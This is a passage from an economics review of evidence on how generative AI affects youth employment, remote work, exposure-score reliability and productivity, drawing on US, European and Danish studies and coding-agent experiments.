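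Frank and colleagues use another method, letting the effect of AI exposure on unemployment claims vary with the Federal Reserve's policy rate. Exposed occupations appear to do much worse after ChatGPT's release, but the effect of the release is no longer significant once this term is included. However, high rates coincide almost exactly with the availability of ChatGPT, so the test cannot easily separate the two causes. The policy rate averaged above 4% in every month from December 2022 to October 2025 and below 4% in every earlier month of their data. That leaves only a few months in 2022 and the modest movements in rates afterwards to distinguish them.

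Tucker isolates monetary policy shocks, which are unexpected changes in policy. If investors expect a rise of half a point and the central bank announces three-quarters, the shock is a quarter-point. Industries with high AI exposure are not especially sensitive to such shocks. Tucker estimates that shocks through 2023 could explain up to a quarter of the relative fall in young people's employment by mid-2025, or about 3 percentage points if the fall was 12%. The shocks don't explain the sudden drop in hires. Tucker's estimate of the role of interest rates is probably the best, but it may be too low, because much of the 2022 tightening was an expected response to inflation, so it doesn't count as a shock.

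Differences between states also suggest that interest rates are not the whole explanation, since the policy rate is the same in every state. Young people's employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 19% in the states with the most Claude use relative to the size of the labour force, and it fell least in the states with the least use. But states that use AI heavily may also have more software companies and remote workers, so this pattern doesn't show that AI caused the fall either.

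### Remote work

Remote work could reduce demand for young employees because they need more supervision than experienced colleagues and learn partly by working beside them. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) test this with records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job postings from the US, the UK, Canada and Australia. They measure an occupation's exposure to remote work by the share of its postings in 2021–2022 that offered at least some remote work.

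The occupations that score high on remote work are mostly the ones that score high on AI, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Software developers are near the top of both lists and janitors near the bottom. A study that includes only one score can therefore pick up the effect of the other. In Lambert and Schindler's comparison within firms, a one-standard-deviation rise in each score changed the junior share of new hires after 2022 by the following amounts:

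| Score | On its own | With both scores included |
|---|---|---|
| Remote work | −1.88 points | −1.57 points |
| Generative AI | −1.59 points | −0.45 points |

This is close to what a simple formula for omitted variables predicts. If $\beta_A$ and $\beta_R$ are the effects of AI and remote work when a regression includes both scores, and $r$ is the correlation between the scores, a regression with only the AI score gives

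$$b_A = \beta_A + r\beta_R$$

With these numbers, $-0.45 + 0.77 \times (-1.57)$ is about −1.66, close to the −1.59 in the table. Most of the apparent effect of AI would then be due to remote work.

The remote-work score records what employers actually offered, while the AI score rates what the technology could do. This difference favours the remote-work explanation, because a regression tends to attribute too much of an effect to the better-measured of two related variables. Lambert and Schindler checked for this with simulations in which AI caused the whole decline and the AI score contained as much random error as real information. The decline was wrongly attributed to remote work in only 4.8% of the simulations, so random error is unlikely to explain the result for remote work. Systematic errors in the AI score could distort the comparison more.

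Lambert and Schindler also looked at firms that had advertised remote jobs in 2021–2022. These firms later reduced the junior share of their hires and postings by 1.0 to 1.3 percentage points more than firms with similar scores for both AI and remote work. Lambert and Schindler couldn't run the same test for AI adoption because they had no equally broad data on which firms adopted it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite evidence that firms which took up remote work were later more likely to adopt generative AI. If so, part of this difference could be an effect of AI.

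Timing is also a problem for the remote-work explanation, since offices closed in 2020 but the junior share of hires fell most clearly from late 2022. Lambert and Schindler suggest that firms changed their hiring only once emergency arrangements had become permanent. That is plausible, but defenders of the AI explanation could appeal to a similar delay to dismiss dates that don't fit their account.

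Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis as closely as they could with ADP data and found that AI exposure still predicts a fall in the junior share of hires after accounting for remote work. The conflict may come from how the studies define a junior worker. The ADP analysis uses age, while Lambert and Schindler use seniority labels that Revelio derives from job titles and work histories. Someone can be junior by title at 35 after a career change, or already senior at 25.

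Findings from job postings also depend on how junior jobs are defined. Lambert and Schindler found that the share of postings asking for no more than three years' experience fell in occupations with high AI or remote-work scores. The New York Fed economists, and Iscenko and Curto Millet, also used Lightcast postings but relied on Lightcast's "junior" and "senior" labels and found no such shift.

Among jobs that people can't easily do from home, young people's employment in the ADP data also grew more slowly in those more exposed to AI, such as bank teller and receptionist. This is the best evidence that remote work isn't the whole explanation.

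Remote work and AI may also work together. In *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* (Forked Lightning), the economist David Deming suggests that the pandemic split junior office jobs into separate pieces and put routine work into a form that machines can read. If a firm moves its junior analysts' work into shared documents and written instructions, then gives some of it to AI and cuts jobs, both changes contributed to the cuts. A regression that divides the job losses between a score for each cause can't represent this combined effect well.

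### France and Canada

*Generative AI*, a study for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues (2026), found that since late 2022 permanent hires of young people have fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others. The number of permanent contracts ending has also fallen, and total employment at firms that report using AI intensively doesn't differ significantly from that at other firms. Headcount can therefore hold steady while young people find fewer openings. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29.

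The French results make it less likely that causes specific to the US fully explain the fall. One such cause is a 2022 tax change that stopped American companies from deducting software development costs immediately. But interest rates also rose in the euro area from July 2022, and in France, too, the jobs that AI can automate overlap with those people can do remotely. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a 28% fall in junior hires in office occupations and notes that jobs people can do remotely are also easier to automate.

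A Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI is to blame for weaker youth hiring, according to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). That doesn't rule out a smaller effect. For example, if youth hiring fell by 10% in jobs not exposed to AI and 15% in exposed ones, a general slowdown could account for two-thirds of the fall in exposed jobs and AI for up to a third.

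## Errors in the scores that say which jobs are exposed

To separate the effects of AI from those of remote work or interest rates, researchers need to measure exposure to AI well. Their exposure scores are either ratings of what AI could do or counts of what users of an AI service do with it.

### Ratings and counts of use

Most exposure ratings are based on *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). People and GPT-4 judged whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering quality. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could do this, 0.5 if it would need additional software, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's score is an average of its task scores. The ratings describe what was feasible in early 2023.

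Some exposure scores measure how people use AI, based on conversation logs from Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. The automation result in the ADP data relies on one of these scores, the Anthropic Economic Index.

Some scores combine feasibility ratings with usage data. In *Labor Market Impacts of AI* (2026), Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic count a task as covered if it appears often enough in work-related Claude use and has a feasibility rating of at least 0.5. By this measure, Claude covers 33% of the tasks in computer and mathematical jobs, although the ratings mark 94% as feasible. In *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi point out that this measure isn't an independent check on the ratings, because a task rated 0 can't count as covered however often people use Claude for it.

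### How much the ratings disagree

Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) gave the 2023 rating instructions and the same tasks to three newer models in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* Average exposure differed 3.6-fold between models, which agreed on as few as 57% of the labels. The choice of model changed the size of estimated labour-market effects by a factor of 2.4 in data on individuals. In county data, changing the model turned a significant negative estimate into an insignificant positive one.

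In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026), three models scored whether AI could learn tasks through reinforcement learning, and their scores correlated at about 0.97. The models could still differ in how strict they are, because correlation doesn't measure that. If one model scores three jobs 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and another scores them 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, the correlation is perfect, but the second model's average is three times as high.

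Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Nine Raters, One Index*, asked nine AI models to rate the same tasks in British jobs. The models ranked jobs similarly, with rank correlations from 0.74 to 0.92, but the share of jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38% depending on the model. Switching between versions of one company's model changed the ratings as much as switching to another company's model.

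Differences in how strictly tasks are rated have little effect on studies that only rank occupations, such as the ADP study, which sorts them into fifths, but they can greatly change counts of "exposed workers". Using the original ratings, which give half credit to tasks that need additional software, Mouchel and colleagues put 36.2 million US workers in occupations scoring above 0.5. The number drops to 5.5 million if those tasks get no credit and rises to 74.1 million if they get full credit. The researchers argue that no data can settle how much credit is right.

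Agreement between models also doesn't show that they are correct, since they may share the same mistakes. Comparing their ratings with a score built in another way is a better test. *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026), which used fourteen models to rate Chinese job ads, found a correlation of 0.79 with an older index that links advances in AI to the abilities each occupation requires. But *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study in which a decade of older scores correlated weakly with one another, and sometimes negatively. Some of those scores measured exposure to earlier kinds of automation, so there was no reason to expect them to match scores for exposure to language models.

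### When a platform supplies the score

Logs have a different problem because the people who use an AI service don't resemble the workforce. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) reports that computer and mathematical work accounts for 32% of consumer Claude conversations and 52% of enterprise ones, but only 3.4% of US employment. Food preparation accounts for 8.8% of employment and 0.7% of consumer conversations.

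They ran the same difference-in-differences regression on the American Community Survey from 2015 to 2024 with ten different exposure scores. A one-standard-deviation rise in exposure was associated with a fall in employment after 2022 of 0.12 to 0.22 percentage points, depending on the score, and the largest estimate was 1.9 times the smallest. Both of these estimates came from scores based on consumer Claude data, one from December 2024 and the other from February 2026. Between those dates, 42% of occupations moved to a different quarter of the exposure ranking.

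The factor of 1.9 excludes two scores that Yin and Ogut adjusted to match the workforce. Including them would make the spread far wider. However, the differences among the ten employment estimates fall just short of statistical significance.

When they applied Anthropic's coverage formula to consumer and enterprise data from the same company, higher exposure went with lower employment in the consumer data and higher employment in the enterprise data, at all three releases they could compare. I would put little weight on this difference. None of the enterprise estimates is statistically significant, and the enterprise data give a negative sign when the score is simply each occupation's share of conversations. Leaving out 2020 and 2021 reverses both signs for two of the releases and makes both positive for the third. The samples also differ, because each score covers a different set of occupations.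 At the latest release, the consumer regression had 5.8 million observations and the enterprise regression had 4.5 million.

The pandemic years matter just as much for Anthropic's published score. Its estimate is −0.139 points when those years are included and −0.003 when they are excluded. Six of the scores also fail a test for pre-trends. Yin and Ogut reply that the spread between scores is informative even without parallel trends. That is fair, but none of these numbers is a credible estimate of what AI did to employment.

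### The error formula

Ordinary random error in a score pulls an estimate towards zero. Yin and Ogut show that errors from a platform's mix of users can behave differently. Let $E$ be an occupation's true exposure and $\beta$ its effect on employment. Write the platform's score as

$$E_p = \lambda E + v$$

Here $\lambda$ is how much the score rises when true exposure rises by one point, and $v$ is the part of the score unrelated to true exposure. Let $\kappa$ be the variance of $E$ divided by the variance of $v$, so a high $\kappa$ means little noise. In a large sample, the estimate tends to

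$$\frac{\beta\lambda\kappa}{\lambda^2\kappa + 1}$$

If a platform attracts far more use from highly exposed occupations, $\lambda$ is above 1. The same job losses are then spread over a wider range of scores, so the estimated effect per point is smaller. Collecting more conversations from the same users makes the score more precise but doesn't change $\lambda$.

The middle column below gives the formula's results for $\kappa = 4$. The last column adapts the formula to scores measured in standard deviations, which Yin and Ogut used in their regressions. The multiplier there is $\lambda\sqrt{\kappa}/\sqrt{\lambda^2\kappa+1}$.

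| $\lambda$ | Estimate per point of score, relative to the true effect | Estimate per standard deviation, relative to the true effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.97 |

Measuring in standard deviations reverses the order, because a higher $\lambda$ then only increases the signal relative to the noise. Measuring this way also prevents the estimate from ever exceeding the true effect.

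The formula also cannot easily produce opposite signs. As long as scores rise with true exposure, $\lambda$ is positive and the estimate has the same sign as $\beta$. For the sign to reverse, the score's errors would have to be correlated with other causes of job loss, which the formula assumes they are not. One obvious candidate is the end of the technology hiring boom, because it hit the occupations that use Claude most.

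### Reweighting to the workforce

Yin and Ogut correct for the mix of users with the ratio

$$\psi = \frac{\text{occupation's share of conversations}}{\text{occupation's share of employment}}$$

For consumer Claude, $\psi$ is about 9.5 for computer and mathematical work and 0.08 for food preparation. Dividing each occupation's score by its $\psi$ therefore lowers the scores for computer and mathematical work and raises those for food preparation. This adjustment shrinks the employment estimate for Anthropic's score by 93%, from −0.139 to −0.010. The estimate for Copilot, whose use is closer to the mix of jobs in the workforce, shrinks by 42%. The occupations at the top of Anthropic's ranking change from statistical assistants, programmers and actuaries to customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers.

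Reweighting can't correct for how people choose which tasks within an occupation to bring to AI. A lawyer may use Claude for drafting but never for a court appearance. Yin and Ogut therefore treat the original and reweighted estimates as the two ends of a range for the true effect, a fall of 0.01 to 0.14 points. The range is valid only if this choice of tasks biases the estimate in the same direction as the mix of occupations does, without reversing the order of the two estimates. They acknowledge that current data can't test this assumption.

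Their own formula gives a reason to doubt the range, because with standardised scores the errors it describes only shrink an estimate. The true effect should therefore be larger than both ends of the range. The range makes sense if something else, such as a slump in computing jobs, made the original estimate too large.

The correction may also be too strong for Anthropic's score. Dividing by $\psi$ suits a score that rises in proportion to the number of conversations. But Anthropic counts a task as covered once it has 100 observations, so 10,000 conversations add no more coverage than 1,000. Dividing the coverage of computing jobs by nine or so therefore removes an excess that mostly did not exist. The correction also changes nothing for the 30% of workers in occupations with zero coverage. The 42% to 93% is therefore better evidence that the estimates are fragile than a measure of how biased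 they were.

### What logs can show about replacement

A log of AI use doesn't record the jobs that disappear because of AI. Suppose ten support agents each have 100 conversations a month with Claude. Their employer then installs another company's chatbot and keeps only two of the agents. Support conversations in Claude's log fall from 1,000 a month to 200, even though AI has replaced most of the team. Yin and Ogut conclude that usage data measure how AI helps its current users more directly than how it replaces workers.

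The logs may still include cases of replacement. Anthropic matches conversations to tasks, not to the user's job, so a shop owner who asks Claude to write an advertisement adds to the count for copywriters. That conversation may have replaced a freelancer's work, but in the log it looks the same as a copywriter asking for help. Similarly, the 32% for computing is the share of conversations about computing tasks, not necessarily the share of users who are programmers. The matching is also rough. Yin and Ogut cite a study by Bick and co-authors in which over 15% of ChatGPT conversations were matched to editing documents, a task found in occupations that employ only 1.6% of workers.

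Labels such as "automation" and "augmentation" describe how a conversation went, so they don't measure whether AI replaced anyone's labour. A programmer who hands Claude a whole set of software tests is automating, but may keep the job and spend the time saved on other work. Refining an advertisement with Claude over ten messages counts as augmentation, even if the shop owner has stopped paying a copywriter. To measure substitution, a researcher would need to know who would have done the work without AI and whether anyone's paid hours fell.

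Anthropic's score gives automated use full weight and augmentation half, which assumes that these labels are related to displacement. The weight given to augmentation can change which jobs look most exposed. If Claude covers 60% of one job's time through augmentation and 40% of another's through automation, the scores are 0.30 and 0.40. If augmentation is weighted at 0.7 instead, the first job scores 0.42 and ranks above the second.

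Anthropic found some support for its score in official job forecasts, which are 0.6 points lower for each additional 10 points of coverage. The ratings alone show no link to the forecasts. However, Yin and Ogut found a positive relationship when they used ChatGPT data and when they used a survey asking workers whether they use AI. The forecasts are predictions, not outcomes, so they can't show which score is right.

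### Which findings depend on the score

The fall in young workers' employment in the ADP payroll data remained after one change of exposure score. When Yin and Ogut replaced the ratings in an early version of the ADP study with enterprise Claude data, the estimated fall in the most exposed jobs shrank from 10% to 7.6%. Anthropic found a similar pattern using its own score and a household survey. Since ChatGPT's release, the rate at which 22- to 25-year-olds start jobs in the most exposed occupations has averaged 14% below its 2022 level, a barely significant result. But in Yin and Ogut's regressions, the estimate for workers under 25 is positive with Anthropic's score and negative with Copilot's.

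Random errors in the exposure ranking would make the measured ADP gap too small. If the true gap were 20 points and a tenth of each group belonged in the other, the measured gap would be 16. Systematic errors are more serious, especially if a score partly measures whether people can do a job from home. Henseke and colleagues used exposure ratings from nine models and found with all of them that British vacancies fell more in exposed occupations after 2022. Once they allowed for remote work, seven models' ratings gave significant positive estimates and two gave small negative ones. The choice of model therefore matters a lot in studies that try to separate the effects of AI and remote work, such as Lambert and Schindler's. The pay gap between more and less exposed jobs narrowed with all nine models' ratings, but the narrowing began before ChatGPT.

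The early fall in job postings doesn't depend much on the type of score, since it appeared both with ratings and with a score based partly on Claude use. The link between automation and young workers' jobs in the ADP data is less certain, because every release of Anthropic's index uses data from the same platform. Repeating the test with ChatGPT or Copilot logs would help show whether the link holds on other platforms.

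The fall in writing work on freelance platforms is a robust finding, because it appeared in three studies that each sorted jobs differently. The comparison of ChatGPT conversations with Upwork posts is more sensitive to the choice of chatbot logs. Web development was losing share on Upwork, but it made up such a tiny share of ChatGPT conversations that it looked like work people don't give to AI. If the comparison had used Claude's logs, where computing makes up a third of conversations, web development might well have looked like a case of substitution.

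## Productivity: Danish registers, employer surveys and experiments

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Payment records, payroll files and job posts don't record output, so they can't show whether AI makes workers more productive, even with a perfect exposure score. If a firm cancels a $1,000 writing contract and pays $30 for a chatbot, its productivity may have risen a lot. But it may instead be publishing half as many articles, or an employee may be spending two days a month writing them.

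### Chatbot users in the Danish registers

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked surveys of AI use to Danish government records of pay and hours. With Statistics Denmark, they surveyed people in 11 occupations where chatbots can save time, including accountants, customer support staff, software developers and teachers. They invited 115,000 workers in late 2023 and again in late 2024, and about 25,000 responded each time. Because they selected the workers from government registers, they could match each response to that person's monthly earnings, hours and occupation up to December 2024.

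By late 2024, about 43% of employers encouraged chatbot use and only 6% banned it. Where employers had done nothing, 41% of workers had used a chatbot at work and 7% used one daily. Where employers encouraged use, bought a company chatbot and trained staff, 93% had used one, 28% used one daily and 19% reported saving over an hour a day. Firm characteristics such as size and age explain only 1.3% of the variation in encouragement within an occupation. Similar workplaces therefore made different choices, which makes them easier to compare.

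The main regression is a difference-in-differences with a separate estimate for every month. In outline:

$$Y_{it} = \alpha_i + X_i'\lambda_t + \sum_{\tau \neq \text{Nov 2022}} \beta_\tau A_i\,\mathbf{1}[t=\tau] + e_{it}$$

Here $Y_{it}$ is worker $i$'s earnings or hours in month $t$, and $A_i$ indicates whether the worker uses chatbots. $X_i$ contains occupation, age, gender and experience, whose effects can change from month to month. The coefficient $\beta_\tau$ measures how much the gap between users and non-users has changed since November 2022. For earnings, the comparison group is non-users whose employers don't encourage chatbot use.

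Users with encouraging employers earned about 9% more than this group, and other users about 4% more, but both gaps existed before ChatGPT and did not widen afterwards. Humlum and Vestergaard rule out average effects on earnings and hours larger than 2%. They also found no effect among daily users, among people who reported saving over an hour a day, or in any of the 11 occupations, although the confidence intervals for individual occupations are wider.

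A similar comparison of workplaces found that total hours did not change by more than 2% where employers encouraged chatbots. Early-career jobs declined in several exposed Danish occupations, as in the US, but not noticeably more at these workplaces. The early-career share of employment started at about 8%, and the estimates rule out a change of more than a third of a percentage point. That is about 4% of early-career jobs, or half the fall that Hosseini and Lichtinger found in junior jobs at US firms that adopted AI. Those US firms were hiring people to build AI into their work, however, which goes further than encouraging chatbot use.

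Humlum and Vestergaard conclude that adoption explains at most a small fraction of the Danish decline, but their own upper limit allows for a larger effect. If the 43% of workplaces that encourage chatbots had each lost a third of a point, the national share would have fallen by 0.14 points, nearly a quarter of the actual 0.6-point fall.

### New tasks and new occupations

In the surveys, about 8% of users took on new tasks because of chatbots where employers had taken no steps on chatbots, and about 17% did where employers had. Of these AI-related tasks, 42% involved producing content, 35% checking AI output or compliance, and 26% fitting AI into the workplace. Among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% reported new work because of AI, mostly from dealing with students' use of it, which takes up hours without adding to what a school produces.

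Chatbot users were also more likely to have changed occupation. By December 2024, they had increased their hours in their current occupation by about 4% of a full-time job relative to non-users, most clearly in IT support. The gap opened only after ChatGPT's release, which is evidence against users having always been more likely to switch. But the survey measured chatbot use after many people had already switched, so some may have started using chatbots because they were new to a job. Humlum and Vestergaard accept that causation could run either way.

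Earnings of chatbot users who switched jobs grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. This is weak evidence that AI raised their pay, because people often change jobs to earn more. Comparing these users with job switchers who don't use chatbots would be a better test.

### What the null result rules out

A null result is informative if its confidence interval is narrow. An interval from −2% to +2% excludes a 5% rise in chatbot users' pay by the end of 2024. Humlum and Vestergaard measured pay and hours, but their data on firms' revenue stopped in 2022, so they could not test whether chatbot users produced more.

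A worker's pay rises only by the part of a productivity gain that the employer passes on. If output per hour rises by $g$ and the employer passes on a share $\pi$, pay rises by $\pi g$. The 2% limit therefore leaves room for large gains:

| Gain in output per hour | Largest share that could have gone into pay |
|---|---|
| 2% | 100% |
| 5% | 40% |
| 10% | 20% |
| 20% | 10% |

Nearly all workers who used chatbots (97.7%) said the tools had not affected their earnings. Some may also have used the productivity gain to make their work easier, which wouldn't appear in pay or recorded hours.

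The 2% limit also depends on how the regression handles earlier trends. Users' earnings were already growing slightly faster before ChatGPT, and the month-by-month estimates, which don't correct for this, exclude only effects above 3%. Humlum and Vestergaard get to 2% by subtracting a separate trend for users, which can also remove part of any effect that builds up slowly. Their estimate for changes of occupation is 1.3% with this correction and about 4% at the end of 2024 without it, and they attribute much of the difference to the trend term. The correction could have reduced an effect on earnings in the same way.

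The sample leaves out some of the people AI might have hurt most. Everyone surveyed was working in one of the 11 occupations in June 2024, so the comparison of users and non-users misses people who had already lost such a job. The researchers partly fixed this by tracking everyone employed at the surveyed workplaces before ChatGPT, including those who later left, and again found no difference in hours. Graduates who never got a first job would show up only in the early-career share. Firms founded after November 2022 have no earlier records for comparison, so the design can't measure effects at new companies built around AI.

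The records also end in December 2024, before AI agents that can carry out long tasks came into wide use. It is less clear whether the result applies to the US. Danish firms can hire and fire about as easily as American ones, and most workers in the study negotiate their pay every year, so rigid rules probably don't explain the result. But Denmark has few of the large technology companies that have gone furthest with AI. Like the US studies of adopters, this one can't detect a hiring freeze that affects both groups equally.

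### What executives report and expect

Researchers can ask employers about productivity directly. Yotzov and colleagues found that over 80% of firms in four countries reported no effect of AI on productivity or employment over the previous three years. Barrero and colleagues report that US executives expected AI to raise productivity by 2.25% and cut headcount by 1.2% over the following three years. These forecasts imply about 1% more output, so a little over half of the expected productivity gain would show up as fewer staff.

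Firms' planned spending would offset much of the expected gain. If an employee produces an illustrative $150,000 of value a year, a 2.25% gain is worth $3,375, and the average of $2,068 per employee that firms planned to spend in 2026 would equal about 60% of that. Planned spending varied widely between firms. The top tenth planned to spend at least $2,800 per employee. Professional and business services planned to spend $3,470, compared with about $900 in manufacturing. Without a cap on the most extreme answers, the overall average would be $3,108.

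In March 2026, executives expected AI to lower hiring over the next 12 months by 0.8% for workers with degrees and 1.1% for those without. These figures may not be comparable with the 1.2% decline over three years, because the question asked about "hiring levels", which executives may not have read as headcount. A firm that employs 100 people and hires 30 a year loses only 0.3 of a job if it cuts hiring by 1%. Barrero and colleagues also consider their employment figures too pessimistic for the whole economy, because the survey leaves out firms that don't exist yet and any extra demand that AI creates.

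In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives and found that most firms had adopted AI only in a shallow way, mainly by buying subscriptions. Executives believed that productivity had risen by much more than their firms' revenue implied. The gains implied by revenue in 2025 were about 0.8% in finance and high-skill services and 0.4% in sectors such as manufacturing, according to a review by the economist Alex Imas (2026), *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* The researchers attribute the gap to revenue lagging behind productivity, but executives may also be overestimating the benefits.

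Self-reports of productivity are unreliable because nobody sees how long the same work would have taken without AI. In an early-2025 experiment by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, software developers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Executives are further from the work and often have to guess from what their staff tell them, so their answers are better evidence of what firms plan to do than of AI's effect on productivity so far.

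### Experiments from 2023 to 2026

Controlled studies measure time or output directly instead of relying on survey respondents' guesses. The best-known ones tested much weaker models than today's, so they are now mainly of historical interest. In 2023, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 444 professionals short writing tasks, and those with ChatGPT finished about 40% faster and wrote better texts. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 customer support agents as their employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. Agents with the assistant resolved about 15% more issues per hour. The least experienced improved by 30–35%, while the most skilled barely improved.

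Early estimates of AI's productivity gains in programming shrank as the tests became more realistic. In GitHub's own 2023 experiment, a single two-hour exercise, developers built a small web server 56% faster with its Copilot assistant. According to the review *Vibe Coding* (2026), this became the most repeated productivity figure in the literature it covers. A later field experiment with nearly 5,000 developers at three companies found a 26% rise in completed pull requests (batches of code submitted for review). But the share of successful software builds fell by 5.5 percentage points, so some of the extra output may have been trial and error.

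METR (2026) tried to repeat its 2025 experiment with newer tools. Developers listed tasks from their own open-source projects, METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one, and they recorded their time:

| Data | Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 experienced contributors | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025 | 10 of the same people | −18% | −38% to +9% |
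| From August 2025 | 47 new recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR considers the newer results unreliable and probably too low, because AI had become too useful for developers to give up. Some refused to take part, and 30–50% of participants said they withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI saves 5% of the time on seven and 60% on three. The average saving is 21.5%, but if the developer withholds those three, the experiment measures 5%. Lower pay for participants probably made this selection bias worse. Agents also made time hard to record, since developers worked on something else while an agent was running.

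*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) avoids this problem by using work records from tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers instead of random assignment. It examines the rollout of two coding agents, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, from January to April 2026. The researchers predicted early adopters' output from that of engineers who never used either tool. Adopters merged 24% more pull requests than predicted (95% interval 14.5% to 33.7%), and the gain did not clearly fade. When the researchers applied the same method to a false start date in October 2025, they found no effect. Since Microsoft engineers already had other AI tools, the 24% measures the additional effect of agents.

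The same study found that engineers merged 50% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on five or more days than in weeks when they didn't use one. This figure is much less convincing than the 24%, because an engineer who is on holiday uses no agent and merges nothing, while one with a week free of meetings uses an agent more and merges more. The 24% has a weakness too, since early adopters may have been about to become more productive for other reasons. Pull requests also don't measure value or hours worked, and engineers can split the same work into more of them. The authors work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, and they acknowledge that this may have influenced the study.

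Some recent experiments measured more than speed. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 software engineers learn a new programming library with or without AI. Those with AI finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance, and scored 50% on a later test, compared with 67% for the others. If AI slows learning, a gain today may reduce productivity later. In a trial of nearly 106,000 Swedish women, AI-supported breast screening cut radiologists' readings by 44% and found 29% more cancers. That system isn't generative AI, but the trial measured labour, output and quality together, which few studies of office work do.

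### From a faster task to a firm's revenue

A large gain on one task can be a small gain for the firm. Suppose developers spend 30% of their week writing code and AI cuts that time by 40%, freeing 12% of the week. If half of the freed time goes on checking the AI's code and waiting for colleagues' approval, output per developer rises by about 6%. If developers are half of the firm's staff and nobody else becomes more productive, the firm's output per employee rises by about 3%.

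In the Danish survey, 85% of users said they spent the time saved on other tasks. Some of those tasks, such as setting up AI tools or writing rules for their use, may bring benefits only years later. Economists call this pattern a productivity J-curve, in which measured productivity first dips while firms put effort into reorganising, then rises.

Even a real gain in output may not increase revenue. Revenue per employee, $R/L$, is the product's price $P$ times output per employee $Q/L$, so in proportional terms

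$$\Delta\ln\frac{R}{L} = \Delta\ln P + \Delta\ln\frac{Q}{L}$$

If output per employee rises by 3% and competition lowers the price by 2%, revenue per employee rises by only about 1%. Customers get most of the benefit, and a study of company accounts does not measure their share.

Revenue per employee can also rise without a gain in efficiency. Suppose a firm with $10 million in revenue and 100 employees replaces five people who cost $100,000 each with AI services that cost a total of $500,000. Its revenue per employee rises by about 5%, although it produces the same output at the same total cost. A study that uses only revenue per employee would count this substitution as higher productivity.

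### Company accounts before and after ChatGPT

Rice and Guerrini (2026), in *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, looked for such changes at listed companies around the world. They used a language model to find statements in 340,361 earnings calls that a company was using AI or investing in it. A firm counted as an adopter once its calls contained such statements in two consecutive quarters. They then matched 1,296 adopters with similar firms in the same sector that had never met this test. The table shows the differences in annual growth after adoption, in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets:

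| Outcome | Before ChatGPT | Since ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | −0.3 (0.4) | −0.7 (0.3) |
| Revenue | −1.8 (0.7) | +0.7 (0.8) |
| Revenue per employee | −1.4 (0.6) | +1.6 (0.9) |

Rice and Guerrini read this as a J-curve followed by the first signs of labour substitution. The change in revenue per employee is fairly good evidence that something improved for adopters, although the +1.6 is not quite significant by itself. About half of the +1.6 comes from slower employment growth rather than faster revenue growth.

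The evidence that substitution began with ChatGPT is weaker. Employment growth slowed by 0.35 points more in the later period than in the earlier one. If the two estimates were independent, the standard error of that difference would be about 0.5, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Companies may also talk about AI without using it. A company about to cut jobs may mention AI to investors to make the cuts sound like progress, so mentions of AI on the calls could predict slower hiring even if AI had replaced nobody.

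Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that AI raised labour productivity at European firms by 4%. To separate cause from effect, they used AI adoption at comparable US firms to predict which European firms would adopt it. This method fails if the firms predicted to adopt AI were becoming more productive for other reasons. Their data run from 2019 to 2024, so much of the AI they cover predates ChatGPT. An earlier US study by Tania Babina and three co-authors found that firms that invested more in AI up to 2018 grew faster in both sales and employment, with no rise in sales per worker. Those firms grew by creating new products rather than by using less labour for each product.

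### National productivity figures

US labour productivity has grown quickly in recent years, but economists disagree about whether AI is a cause. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, sees a small boost from AI and calls the signs of it "debatable and not large". He also estimates that data centre construction and the accompanying stock market boom have raised US GDP by about 0.6%. That figure measures additional spending, so it doesn't show that AI has made workers more productive.

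Furman estimated in July 2026 that AI may have added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019, according to 冯 (2026) in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. Productivity grew by about 2.1% a year over that period, or roughly 14% in all, so AI would account for about one-thirtieth of the growth. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also find only small effects so far and attribute the recent pickup mostly to factors that predate generative AI.

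Labour productivity can rise simply because workers have more equipment. Economists therefore also calculate total factor productivity, which is the part of growth that additional labour and capital don't explain:

$$\Delta\ln\frac{Y}{L} = \Delta\ln TFP + \alpha\,\Delta\ln\frac{K}{L}$$

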